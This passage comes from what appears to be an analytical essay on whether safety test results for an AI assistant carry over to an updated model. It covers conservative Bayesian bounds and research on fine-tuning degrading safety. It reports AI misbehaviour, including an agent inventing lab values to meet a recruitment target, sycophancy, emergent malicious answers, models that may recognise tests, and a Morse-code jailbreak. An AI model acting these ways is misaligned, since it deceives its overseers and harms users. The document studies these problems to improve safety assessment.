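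After an update, Reynolds asks the firm to re-examine only the links whose object, conditions or assumptions have changed. The firm can usually keep its task definitions, reference answers, scoring method and evidence about unchanged parts. If the model changes materially, the firm needs new evidence about its outputs. Our developer could therefore reuse the 10,000 test requests and the grader, but would have to collect B's answers. If a supplier won't reveal what it has changed, the firm should authorise a narrower use or attach conditions.

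The developer should also compare the two versions answer by answer. Reynolds analyses a dataset in which researchers added irrelevant text to test questions for several models. In the typical comparison, the average score changed by less than one percentage point, while scores on individual questions changed by nearly seven points on average, some up and some down. B could likewise match A's total score but fail on different requests.

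The update rule has a serious weakness, however, because somebody must already know which links a change touches, and after a month of training the developer doesn't know this. On a strict reading, the rule reopens every claim about what the model does, since training can affect any behaviour. On a looser reading, the developer decides which changes are "material", and that decision may depend on an untested belief about what training does. Reynolds concedes that observations alone never determine which differences are worth investigating. He also accepts that an evaluator can rescue a failing claim by narrowing it until it passes, and that nobody has yet studied whether his audit leads to better decisions.

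The audit is still better than leaving the assumption unstated. If the developer writes "this training does not affect medical answers" beside the field that changed, a colleague can ask for the evidence. But the audit only identifies the missing premise, and evidence for that premise has to come from elsewhere.

### Premises that would connect A to B

Suppose the board wants to use A's record in predicting how often B will fail. Depending on the account it adopts, it could rely on one of these bridging premises:

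- **Uniformity:** the low failure rate of past versions is a lasting effect of the training process, not a coincidence, and the latest training belongs to the same process.
- **Reichenbach and Salmon:** A's and B's answers form one homogeneous class, so knowing which version wrote an answer doesn't change the expected frequency of failure.
- **Goodman:** people have successfully projected "safe" across modifications of this kind, and have done so more often than they have projected "safe until modified".
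- **Bayesian updating:** B's failure probability is likely to lie within a stated distance of A's, judging by how much similar modifications changed earlier versions.
- **Norton:** a known fact about this modification prevents it from affecting the behaviour in question, as with the typeface.
- **Mayo:** the tests that exposed flaws in earlier versions would very probably expose a harmful effect of this modification in B. The board may rely on this only after B has taken those tests and passed.
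- **Reynolds:** the records for A and B match in all five fields, or separate evidence covers each difference, and nothing that the inference relies on, such as the filter's success rate, changes between the versions.

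## How much doubt a change adds

When engineers replace the software that shuts down a reactor or controls a train, they have to ask how far the old system's record supports the new one. Since the early 1990s, a group of researchers, mostly at City, University of London, has worked on the statistics of this question. They calculate what follows from an assessor's degree of confidence in a bridging premise, without trying to establish that the premise is true.

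### Testing one system

If a system fails on a randomly drawn request with probability p, and the requests don't affect one another, it passes n requests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find out what 3,000 passes without a failure show, we set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.000998

After 3,000 tests without a failure, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the system's failure probability is at most about 0.1%. This means that a system with a higher failure probability would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. The 95% is not the probability that this system is within the limit, which also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before testing.

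Dividing 3 by the number of passes gives nearly the same answer, so confirming a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 passes in a row. Assistant A, which fails at exactly that rate, would have only a 5% chance of passing all 30,000.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered a tester who starts with no idea of a system's failure rate and then sees it run for a period t₀ without failing. For this tester, the probability of a further period t without failure should be t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. So if B gives 10,000 harmless answers, there is about an even chance that at least one of the next 10,000 will be harmful. At a million requests a day, B would write those in less than 15 minutes.

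This is a serious limit for systems that must almost never fail. Passenger aircraft are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. A tester would have to observe a billion hours of operation, or more than 100,000 years, to have an even chance of another billion hours without failure.

A tester who wants to claim more needs a stronger initial belief, which might be based on earlier products. If n products of the same process all succeeded, and the tester began with no opinion about the process, the next one will succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). For the developer's five safe versions, this gives 6/7, or about 86%. Littlewood and Strigini thought their formula was probably too generous, because it treats the products as interchangeable and they knew of no convincing measure of how similar two programs are.

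### Assuming the worst that the evidence allows

A Bayesian assessor needs a prior, and hardly anyone can justify a complete one. An assessor might have good reason to be 90% sure that a system fails on at most 1 request in 10,000, but not know how to spread the other 10% over the higher failure rates. Assessors often fill the gap with a mathematically convenient distribution, which may make the result more optimistic than the evidence supports.

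In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. Many priors fit those beliefs, and the assessor uses whichever gives the worst answer. In the example, the worst prior puts 90% of the probability at a failure rate of 0.0001, the highest in the good range, and the remaining 10% at 1, where the system always fails. The *expected* failure probability, the average over these possibilities, is then 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.10009. This is also the probability that the system fails on the next random request.

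In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) explain that such a lopsided prior represents the most cautious reading consistent with the assessor's beliefs, not the beliefs themselves. If the result is still acceptable with this prior, the assessor doesn't need to settle the prior's details.

### The no-worse bound

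*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extends this method to an old system A and its replacement B. In the simplest case, the assessor knows A's failure probability, p, and has confidence c that B fails no more often than A (the *no-worse claim*). French railway law and American rules for medical devices rely on similar ideas, but Littlewood and colleagues found that nobody had expressed these ideas mathematically.

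The bound takes three steps:

1. With probability c, B is no worse than A, so its failure probability is at most p.
2. With probability 1 − c, B is worse. The assessor has set no limit on how much worse, so its failure probability could be as high as 1.
3. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives E(B) ≤ c × p + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − (1 − p)c, where E(B) is B's expected failure probability.

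For our assistants, p is 0.0001.

| Confidence c that B is no worse | Contribution of A's failure rate | Contribution of doubt about the change | Bound on B's expected failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00009 | 0.1 | 0.1001 |
| 0.99 | 0.000099 | 0.01 | 0.0101 |
| 0.999 | 0.0000999 | 0.001 | 0.0011 |
| 0.9999 | 0.00009999 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0001 |

A developer who is 99% sure that the extra training did no harm can therefore conclude only that B's expected failure probability is at most about 1%, which is a hundred times A's rate. Nearly all of this bound comes from the doubt about the training. Even if A's failure probability were zero, the bound would drop only from 1.01% to 1%. The developer would have to be about 99.99% sure that the training did no harm before A's own failures added as much to the bound as the doubt.

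In practice, developers don't know A's failure probability exactly, which weakens the bound further. If a developer is 99% sure that A fails on at most 1 request in 10,000, and 99% sure that B is no worse, the bound rises to 0.0201, because in the worst case the two doubts never overlap and so add up.

It is reasonable to allow for a B that fails on every request, because other software has failed this way. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) mentions that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Engineers had reused a navigation unit from Ariane 4 and wrongly believed that conditions on the new rocket would be no more demanding.

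For an assistant, the developer can usually exclude anything so extreme. If even a bad B would fail on no more than a fraction w of requests, the bound becomes cp + (1 − c)w. With c at 0.99 and w at 0.001, it is 0.000109, only slightly above A's own rate. A 1% doubt therefore matters very little when there is good evidence that B fails at most ten times as often as A, though it matters a great deal when nobody knows how bad B could be. Even a short test of B can provide some of that evidence.

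### What fresh tests of B add

Once B has passed n tests, the worst case is no longer a B that always fails, because such a B would have failed the first test. The worst prior now gives B the failure probability p with probability c, and some higher value z with probability 1 − c. By Bayes' rule, the expected failure probability after n passes is

E = [c × p(1 − p)ⁿ + (1 − c) × z(1 − z)ⁿ] / [c(1 − p)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − z)ⁿ]

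The passes nearly rule out a very high z, and a z close to p does little harm, so the worst value lies in between, at z = 1 − (1 − E) × n/(n + 1). We can find it by guessing E, calculating z, putting z back into the formula for E, and repeating until both values stop changing.

For 100 passes with c at 0.99, z comes out at about 0.01004:

- A B as good as A passes all 100 tests with probability 0.9999^100 = 0.9900. Multiplying by its prior probability of 0.99 gives 0.9801.
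- A B that fails with probability 0.01004 passes them all with probability 0.3647. Multiplying by its prior probability of 0.01 gives 0.00365.
- E = (0.9801 × 0.0001 + 0.00365 × 0.01004) / (0.9801 + 0.00365) ≈ 0.000137.

With c at 0.5, z is about 0.01274, and a B that bad passes with probability 0.2774. The two weights are 0.4950 and 0.1387, so E = (0.4950 × 0.0001 + 0.1387 × 0.01274) / 0.6337 ≈ 0.00287.

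The same calculation for longer tests gives the following bounds, expressed as expected failures per million requests, or per day for our assistants.

| Confidence c | B untested | 100 passes | 3,000 passes | 10,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500,050 | 2,867 | 193 | 128 |
| 0.9 | 100,090 | 491 | 113 | 104 |
| 0.99 | 10,099 | 137 | 101 | 100 |

By the earlier formula, a hundred passes alone give 95% confidence only that B fails on less than about 3% of requests. But combined with A's record and 99% confidence in the no-worse claim, they cut the bound from about 10,099 failures a day to 137. The tests make it unlikely that B is terrible, and the no-worse claim makes it unlikely that B is moderately bad, which a hundred tests could easily miss.

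The table assumes that B passes every test, which becomes less likely as the number of tests grows. If B is exactly as good as A, it has a 74% chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row and a 37% chance of passing 10,000, so a developer who required 10,000 straight passes would reject it more often than not.

If B fails one of its tests, the developer may retrain it and restart the count from zero. Salako and Muhammad describe a more cautious rule from Littlewood and Wright, under which the developer keeps the whole test history and assumes that retraining changed nothing. In their example, the tester wants to be 99% sure that the next 46 requests will go well, and starts by treating every failure probability as equally likely. The tester needs 4,602 requests if none fails. If one does, the rule requires 9,229 in total, which is more than the tester would need by starting again after the failure.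 A conservative Bayesian who specifies only part of the same prior needs 46,861 requests if none fails, or 52,320 if one does.

No entry in the main table is below 100, A's rate, and more passes wouldn't change that. The developer has said only that B is probably no worse than A, so the worst case always allows for B failing as often as A. A board that compared B's worst case with A's known rate would therefore never replace A. The bound is more useful to a board with a fixed limit. If the limit is 200 expected failures a day, for example, a developer with only 50% confidence that B is no worse could meet it with 3,000 passes.

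### Why A's distribution is an optimistic prior for B

Littlewood and colleagues show that giving B the same prior as A and then updating it on B's tests can be optimistic, even when the developer is certain that B is no worse than A.

To see why, suppose the developer doesn't know A's failure rate and thinks it equally likely to be 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000. If the developer has the same prior for B, B's expected failure probability is 0.000505. After B passes 10,000 tests, this falls to 0.00001, because a system that failed on 1 request in 1,000 would almost never pass them all.

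But B may be better than A, and that is harder to detect. Suppose B fails as often as A if A is the good kind, and on 1 request in 5,000 if A is the bad kind. B is then never worse than A. Before any tests, its expected failure probability is only 0.000105, so giving it A's prior was cautious. But a B that fails on 1 request in 5,000 has a 14% chance of passing all 10,000 tests, so a clean result doesn't rule it out. After B passes them all, its expected failure probability is 0.000035, more than three times what the developer calculated from A's prior.

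The developer wrongly assumed that if B was bad, it would be bad enough for the tests to catch. An improvement that turns a glaring fault into an occasional one makes B safer, but it also makes a clean test result less informative.

### Grounds for a no-worse claim

The calculations don't give a value for c, so the developer has to find one. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) describes six situations that could justify confidence in a no-worse claim, each with its own reason for doubt. In some of them, A and B are two settings for one system rather than two systems.

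| Situation | Why B should be no worse | Why it might be worse anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers built B to the same specification with better methods | Such methods usually produce fewer faults | B may be an unusually poor product of a good process, or A an unusually good product of a poor one |
| B is A with known faults removed | Some of A's failures will no longer occur | Repairs sometimes introduce new faults |
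| B is A with an independent safety monitor added | B fails only in cases where A also fails | Added safety parts occasionally cause failures |
| A is a test setting with more of the inputs known to cause trouble, and B is normal use | The system meets fewer hard cases in use | The testers may have misjudged which cases are hard, or their test software may be faulty |
| The same, but testers know only that such inputs tended to cause trouble in earlier systems | The system should do better in use on average | This particular system may not follow the usual pattern |
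| A product with a good record moves from setting A to a gentler setting B | It meets fewer difficult inputs than before | It may prove less reliable there for reasons nobody foresaw |

For an AI assistant, the argument that a change adds little doubt is strongest when the change is a safety monitor. If the developer leaves A's model alone and adds a filter that can only block answers, every harmful answer that gets through is one that A would have given without the filter. The developer can't argue this after a month of further training, because training changes the model itself. The filter argument isn't perfect, because a user whose request is blocked may rephrase it until something harmful gets through.

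Demanding test settings can also work for assistants. Suppose A fails on 1 in 1,000 hostile requests and 1 in 100,000 ordinary ones. Its failure probability is 0.000505 in a test with equal numbers of each, but 0.0000595 in use if 5% of real requests are hostile. The developer can safely use the higher figure without knowing the exact share of hostile requests, as long as that share is below half.

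Littlewood and colleagues suggest a c of 0.5 for repairs, reasoning that programmers who set out to remove a fault improve the program more often than they make it worse. They knew of no one who had put a number on such a belief in practice. The suggestion doesn't clearly apply to our developer, who may have spent the month making B better at mathematics. Even for real repairs, the case weakens over time. In data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the average time to the next failure less than quadrupled. Repairs tend to remove the most frequent faults first, so later repairs bring smaller gains, but there is no limit to the damage a bad one can do.

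The developer could instead estimate c from the history of similar changes. Five versions ending with A involve four modifications. If none of them made the assistant worse, the formula (n + 1)/(n + 2) gives 5/6, or about 83%. To reach 99%, the developer would need 98 harmless modifications in a row, and to reach 99.9%, 998. Someone would also need to have measured each version well enough to know it was no worse than the one before.

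A longer clean record for A can increase the number of tests that B needs. Salako and colleagues found this when they modelled a self-driving car that had covered many miles in one city without a fatal accident and was about to move to another. At first, each additional mile in the old city reduced the number of miles needed in the new one. After several hundred million miles, the number needed began to rise without limit.

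The reason is that the stated beliefs allow a small chance that the car is almost perfect in the old city but not quite good enough in the new one. A very long record in the old city makes it more credible that the car is almost perfect there, which also makes this pessimistic combination more credible. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object that experience doesn't support such a combination. They agree, but reply that an assessor who wants to exclude it must say so and give evidence. For our assistants, this would mean evidence that B is more likely to be safe if A is very safe.

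### Releasing in stages

A developer can also learn about B by giving it to a few users first and adding more as long as nothing goes wrong. Bishop and colleagues worked out how fast a developer can add users, with self-driving cars in mind. Testing these cars before release is impractically slow, because a company would need about 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that its car causes no more deaths per mile than the average American driver.

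An assessor can ask how much longer the system can run before the chance of a mishap exceeds an agreed limit, rather than what its failure rate is. The assessor starts with some confidence that the system will never cause a mishap, and makes the most pessimistic assumption about the remaining possibilities. For a 5% limit, an initial confidence of 92% allows the next stage to be five times as long as all the mishap-free operation so far. An initial confidence of 82% allows it to be only as long as that operation, and 50% allows only a fifth of that length.

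This applies to B only if the mishap is so rare that B might never cause it, such as explaining how to make a nerve agent. Say the developer is 92% sure that B never will, and gives B 1% of the traffic for ten days, which is 100,000 requests. If there is no mishap, the developer can be 95% confident that there will be none in the next 500,000 requests. Those would take 50 days at the same level of traffic but only 12 hours at full traffic. Steady growth also shortens the period. If the developer adds users at a constant rate from the start, a year without a mishap justifies the same confidence for about 17 more months, rather than the five years it would with a fixed number of users.

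Three things limit the method for assistants. First, the developer must justify the initial 92%, and Bishop and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify a substantial chance of perfection for a complex system that depends on machine learning. They suggest using a very low failure probability instead of zero, but this works only for stages short enough that the probability adds almost no risk. Second, a single mishap destroys all the confidence gained so far. Third, the calculation assumes that the system doesn't change. If the developer modifies B every few weeks, it must rebuild confidence from nothing for each new version, unless it can defend another no-worse claim.

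### Do the assumptions hold for AI assistants?

The formulas assume that test requests resemble real ones. Bishop and colleagues warn against using a car's summer driving to predict how it will perform in winter. The requests an assistant receives can change even faster, for example when a hospital adopts it or a school term begins. A developer can partly correct for this by measuring the failure rate for each type of request and weighting the rates by the expected mix, as in the example of hostile and ordinary requests. This doesn't help with types of request that nobody thought to measure.

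Hostile users make the problem worse, because they look for whatever the tests missed. Suppose B gives a harmful answer to every dangerous request written in Morse code, and 1 in 100,000 requests is of this kind. A random sample of 30,000 requests has about a 74% chance of containing none of them. If somebody then publishes the trick and 1% of requests start to use it, B's failure probability rises above 0.01 even though B hasn't changed. The inputs to a public assistant depend on where its weak points are, unlike the inputs to a weather balloon or a brake, so a developer would need either a limit on how common any one attack can become or a separate claim about how B performs under attack.

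The independence of the tests is also doubtful. A test set of 10,000 requests may consist of 100 basic questions, each rephrased 100 times. If B handles all the versions of a question in the same way, the developer has in effect run only 100 tests. If B passes them all, the developer can be 95% confident only that B fails on less than about 3% of such questions, rather than the 0.03% that 10,000 independent tests would support. In practice the tests will overlap less than this, but Salako and Muhammad report earlier work in which even slight departures from independence greatly changed the conclusions.

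Finally, the formulas assume that B behaves the same way in tests and in use, but some models don't. Suppose the developer is 99% sure that B fails on 1 request in 10,000 everywhere, but allows a 1% chance that B recognises tests and never fails them, whatever it does in use. After 10,000 clean passes, the probability that B recognises tests rises from 1% to 2.7%, because a B that recognises tests was certain to pass them all, while a B that fails at the same rate everywhere had only a 37% chance. More clean passes would raise this probability further, whereas a good result in an unannounced trial with real users would reduce it.

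## What happens to test results when a model is changed

To judge how confident to be that a changed model is no worse than the original, a developer needs evidence about how modifications affect AI models. Some evidence shows only what can happen when a model that has passed its tests is modified. Evidence about how often these effects occur is more useful for a release decision but harder to collect.

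### Models that answer alike but learn differently

A model's answers don't reveal how it will respond to training. Suppose a tiny model multiplies any number it receives by two weights, *a* and *b*. One version has the weights 2 and 3, and another has 1 and 6. Both multiply by 6, so they always give the same answer. A trainer now gives each version one training step toward answering 5 when the input is 1. The usual training method changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the other weight. With an error of 1 and a step size of 0.1, *a* falls by 0.1 × *b*, and *b* falls by 0.1 × *a*.

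| | Copy with weights 2 and 3 | Copy with weights 1 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to 1 before the lesson | 6 | 6 |
| Weights after the lesson | 1.7 and 2.8 | 0.4 and 5.9 |
| Answer to 1 after the lesson | 4.76 | 2.36 |

One copy ends up close to the right answer, while the other overshoots badly.

In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) call a model aligned if it never gives an answer from a list of forbidden answers, and robustly aligned if this stays true after one training step of any size on a given set of examples. They prove that, under mild mathematical conditions, an aligned model need not be robustly aligned, and even unlimited questioning cannot establish that it is. This holds for any list of forbidden answers and any set of training examples, including harmless examples unrelated to the list.

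This can happen because large models have many more weights than they need to produce their answers, so many different settings of the weights give exactly the same answers. Some of these settings respond very differently to the same further training. The number of forbidden answers that can stay hidden in a model this way can grow in proportion to the number of spare weights.

The definition is stricter than most developers need. Assistant A fails on 1 request in 10,000, so it isn't aligned by this definition even before an update. The theorem limits only what a developer can learn from A's answers. The developer can still carry out the training and then test B, or study the weights directly.

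To see whether this could happen in a real language model, Bakman and colleagues compared Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, with a version they had deliberately made fragile. They gave each version a single training step on 32 harmless examples. Before and after the step, they tested both on AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful requests, and used another AI model to judge whether each answer was safe.

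| Share of safe answers on AdvBench | Ordinary model | Fragile model |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.975 | 0.954 |
| After a step on general instructions | 0.973 | 0.085 |
| After a step on general instructions from a different collection | 0.987 | 0.223 |
| After a step on maths problems | 0.975 | 0.923 |

The fragile model gave about 23 harmful answers before the update and about 460 after one training step on general instructions. One training step on maths problems caused little increase, so a developer who had tried only that update might have concluded that the model was robust.

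Salmon's argument relied on rival hypotheses that fit the same test results. Bakman and colleagues have built a model for which the pessimistic hypothesis, "safe until the next update", is true. Their experiment shows that such models are possible, but not how likely they are. They emphasise that they do not claim such models commonly arise in standard training, although they think milder forms might. They also concede that their fragile model doesn't answer every question exactly as the ordinary one does, so a sufficiently thorough test might have distinguished the two.

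The ordinary models are better evidence about normal practice. Llama's score hardly moved after any of the updates. Mistral 7B, the other ordinary model, gave 107 harmful answers after one step on maths problems, up from 74, and its share of safe answers fell from 0.852 to 0.786. This change is small compared with the collapse of the fragile models, but the same proportional increase would raise A's failures from 100 a day to 145, which our developer would notice.

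### What ordinary fine-tuning does

Companies often *fine-tune* a finished model, which means training it further for a particular use. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues studied the effects for the Canadian AI Safety Institute in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025). They trained two small open models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, each on two popular collections of general questions and answers, using versions of the collections that left out anything related to safety. After each of five passes through the data, they gave the models 440 unsafe requests and counted how many the models fulfilled.

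The fine-tuned models fulfilled substantially more unsafe requests than the originals in every case, but the size of the increase was hard to predict. Fraser and colleagues repeated each training run five times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices made during training. In the most extreme case, Llama fulfilled 73% of the requests after training with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests, although the data and settings were the same. A developer who had tested one of these models could not have assumed the same result for the other.

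Bakman and colleagues also took their general instructions from Alpaca, one of the two collections. Their single training step on those instructions left ordinary Llama almost unchanged. Fraser and colleagues trained for more than 1,100 steps. The comparison is rough because the models and settings also differed, but it is a reason not to infer that a month of training is harmless just because each step looks harmless.

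Next, Fraser and colleagues asked whether the damage came from the new material or from training itself. They had Llama answer the same questions, then trained it on its own answers. Harmfulness rose much less, and after one pass through one of the collections it fell slightly. The new material therefore seems to be the main cause. Norton thinks this sort of local fact can license an induction. If it held for larger models, our developer would have more reason to trust A's results when the new training data resembled what A would have written.

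The 150 fine-tuned versions saved in the study all came from two small models and two sets of questions, so they count for far less than 150 independent cases. The training data also contained no examples of refusals, which a careful developer could have included. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, the model became less harmful, and they suspect that OpenAI adds safety measures during or after its customers' training. Fulfilling a request is also not always harmful. One model, asked for insults for a mother-in-law at Easter dinner, made a gloomy remark about the economy, and the automatic grader counted this as a fulfilled request.

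Training can also change behaviour that has no obvious connection with the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws that it didn't mention to the user. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and some of these answers said that AI should rule over humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, whereas the original model never did. In a comparison experiment, the training code was just as flawed, but the users in the training data explained that they needed it for a class on security. The model trained on this data did not become malicious.

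The researchers chose the questions, so the 20% figure does not estimate how often such a model would misbehave in normal use. But the experiment is evidence against saving effort by retesting only the abilities that the new training targeted, because a developer who had retested only the model's coding ability would have missed the malicious answers.

### Comparing one release with the next

Commercial releases go through much more safety work than most fine-tuned models in experiments. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents break rules to meet a target. Its 2026 revision compares nine newer models with their predecessors.

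In one of the benchmark's 40 scenarios, the agent recruits patients for a clinical trial, and the user insists on at least 50 eligible patients a day. Only 30 patients qualify, but another 25 have a lab result just above the limit. MiniMax M2.7 treated these 25 results as possible data entry errors and overwrote them with invented values that met the criterion. Each scenario has two wordings, one that demands that the agent reach the target and one that only gives it an incentive to do so. Four AI models graded the runs, and Li and colleagues ignored any grade that a model gave its own run.

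| Product line | Versions | Misconduct, older version | Misconduct, newer version | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.1 to 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 |
| GPT | 5.1 to 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 |
| Qwen (small) | 3-30B to 3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 0905 to 2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus | 4.5 to 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 |
| GLM | 4.6 to 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 |
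| MiniMax M | 2 to 2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 |
| Qwen (large) | 3-Max to 3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0 to 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 |

The rate of misconduct rose in four product lines and fell in five. With about 80 runs per model, most of these changes could be due to chance. Only the increases for Grok and GPT are clearly too large for chance to explain. On a separate measure of how serious the misconduct was, GLM, MiniMax and Gemini improved by more than chance would explain.

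The older results had some predictive value. The three product lines with the lowest rates among the older models also had the lowest rates among the newer ones, in the same order. Someone who knew only that GPT-5.1 had a rate of 6.3% could have correctly predicted that GPT-5.5 would do better than most of its rivals, but probably would not have predicted that the rate would more than triple.

The newer model was no worse in five of nine cases if every increase counts as a deterioration, and in seven of nine if only the two clear increases count. The first figure is close to the even odds that Littlewood and colleagues suggested for repairs. Neither figure would justify 99% confidence that a changed model is no worse, though these releases may have involved far larger changes than a month of training. Li and colleagues warn that their benchmark is a stress test and does not estimate how often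 agents misbehave in real use. No person checked the AI judges' grades.

Other comparisons differ on whether newer models are safer. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave 726 hostile requests to two generations of models from four companies and had people rate the answers. The attacks worked more often on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 than on their predecessors, while the newer models from Mistral and Alibaba did somewhat better than the older ones. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright less often. Some of the difference may come from the raters, because 17 people rated the older models and 12 rated the newer ones. However, one of the two analyses corrects for how strict each rater was.

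By contrast, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that newer models tended to have lower violation rates. Across 72 models, the rank correlation between release date and violation rate was −0.612, where −1 would mean that every newer model did better than every older one. Violation rates fell consistently for GPT and Claude models but less consistently for Gemini and Qwen. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that models from the same family refuse and comply at similar rates across several generations. For example, in a test about demographic groups, the share of unsafe answers stayed below 0.12% from Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 8B.

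These results can all be true, because each study tested different versions for different behaviours. A newer GPT model may be better at refusing dangerous commands to a hospital robot but more likely to falsify records when it has an incentive to. Calling the newer model simply safer or less safe would then be misleading.

An average can hide a mix of gains and losses. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior – and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) compared models on conversations in which users wanted emotional support. Most model families improved steadily, but GPT-5 did much worse than GPT-4.1 at holding back from giving advice, and its overall score hid the decline. Comparing only two versions can also mislead. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) measured the gap between models' ability to write working code and their ability to write secure code. For models from Qwen,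 Z.ai and Moonshot, the gap was smaller in the newest version than in the first, but it had widened in between.

Reusing old attacks can also mislead developers. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) tested Google's open Gemma models with attacks developed for each one. These attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time against Gemma 2, 33.7% against Gemma 3 and 12.3% against Gemma 4. But attacks developed for the other generations worked on Gemma 3 only 4.5% to 6.7% of the time. A developer who tested Gemma 3 with the attacks developed for Gemma 2 would have thought it much safer than it was.

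Mitra ran the experiment only three times per model, too few to establish statistically that safety got worse and then better. A second AI judge agreed with only 74% of the harmful labels it checked. The gap between old and new attacks is still large enough to matter for our developer, who could reuse A's ordinary test requests for B but should ask the red team to search for attacks on B from scratch.

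### Updates that come with a guarantee

A developer could restrict training so that it can't break a requirement, instead of retesting the model afterwards. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this. Before an update, the method calculates a region around the current weights in which every setting of the weights meets a stated requirement. If training pushes the weights outside the region, the method moves them back in. The guarantee holds for any training data and any training method.

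Take the tiny model with weights of 2 and 3. If *a* stays between 1.9 and 2.1, and *b* stays between 2.9 and 3.1, the model's answer to an input of 1 must lie between 1.9 × 2.9 = 5.51 and 2.1 × 3.1 = 6.51. Training the model to answer 5 would have changed the weights to 1.7 and 2.8. The method moves them back to 1.9 and 2.9, so the model answers 5.51 instead of 5.

The same method would work for the copy with weights of 1 and 6, even though the lesson changes that copy more. The theorem about questioning does not rule this out, because the developer now looks inside the model.

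Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on small image classifiers. For larger models, they trained only the last layer. In one experiment, they froze commercial language models that turn text into lists of numbers, and trained a single layer on top to recognise hate speech. They could guarantee a minimum accuracy on the original data while the layer learned from new data. The guarantee sometimes made the layer learn the new task slightly less well.

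This is hard to apply to a whole assistant, mainly because the calculated limits become looser with every layer of the model. In a deep model, the early layers may have to stay almost frozen for the guarantee to be useful, so our developer's month of training might achieve very little.

The method is also hard to use for rare failures. The developer can check the requirement only on a sample of cases, so the method includes a safety margin for sampling error. At 95% confidence, the margin for a failure rate is √(ln 20 / 2N), where N is the number of cases. If B must fail on no more than 1 request in 10,000, the margin alone exceeds that limit until N reaches about 150 million. A formula designed for rare events would need far fewer cases.

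If a model must preserve every earlier task, its weights have to stay where the regions that work for each task overlap, which leaves less room for change with each update. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, consider it an open question whether protections shown at one stage survive a long series of varied updates.

The guarantee also covers only the property the developer has written down, and only changes to the weights. For agents that also revise their own memory, tools or workflows, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recommends measuring safety repeatedly rather than once.

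### Four changes to commercial systems

Company reports show how testing can fail in practice, but they are a poor guide to how often it fails, because companies seldom publish explanations of updates that went well. The four cases here cover changes to training, instructions, serving software and model version.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and encouraging their anger and impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. This illustrates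 Reynolds's point that good evidence for each part of an argument may not support the whole.

The update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific release test for sycophancy. It trusted the evaluation and trial results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. In Popper's terms, the user trial was a very weak test for sycophancy. People often enjoy flattery, so a sycophantic model might have been more likely to pass than an honest one.

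xAI's failure in July 2025 didn't involve the weights. For about 16 hours, its assistant Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler on the social network X. In an apology on X, xAI blamed a change to the code around the model, which had accidentally brought back some old instructions. These told Grok not to worry about offending people who were politically correct, and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. When a thread contained hateful posts, Grok continued in the same style.

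xAI described the tests it ran afterwards, in which staff experimented with the instructions to find the lines responsible. A test of the language model alone could not have revealed the fault, however thorough it was, because the language model was the same as before. Even a test of the complete system might have missed it if the testers had used only polite conversations. The harmful answers depended on both the old instructions and the posts that Grok was reading.

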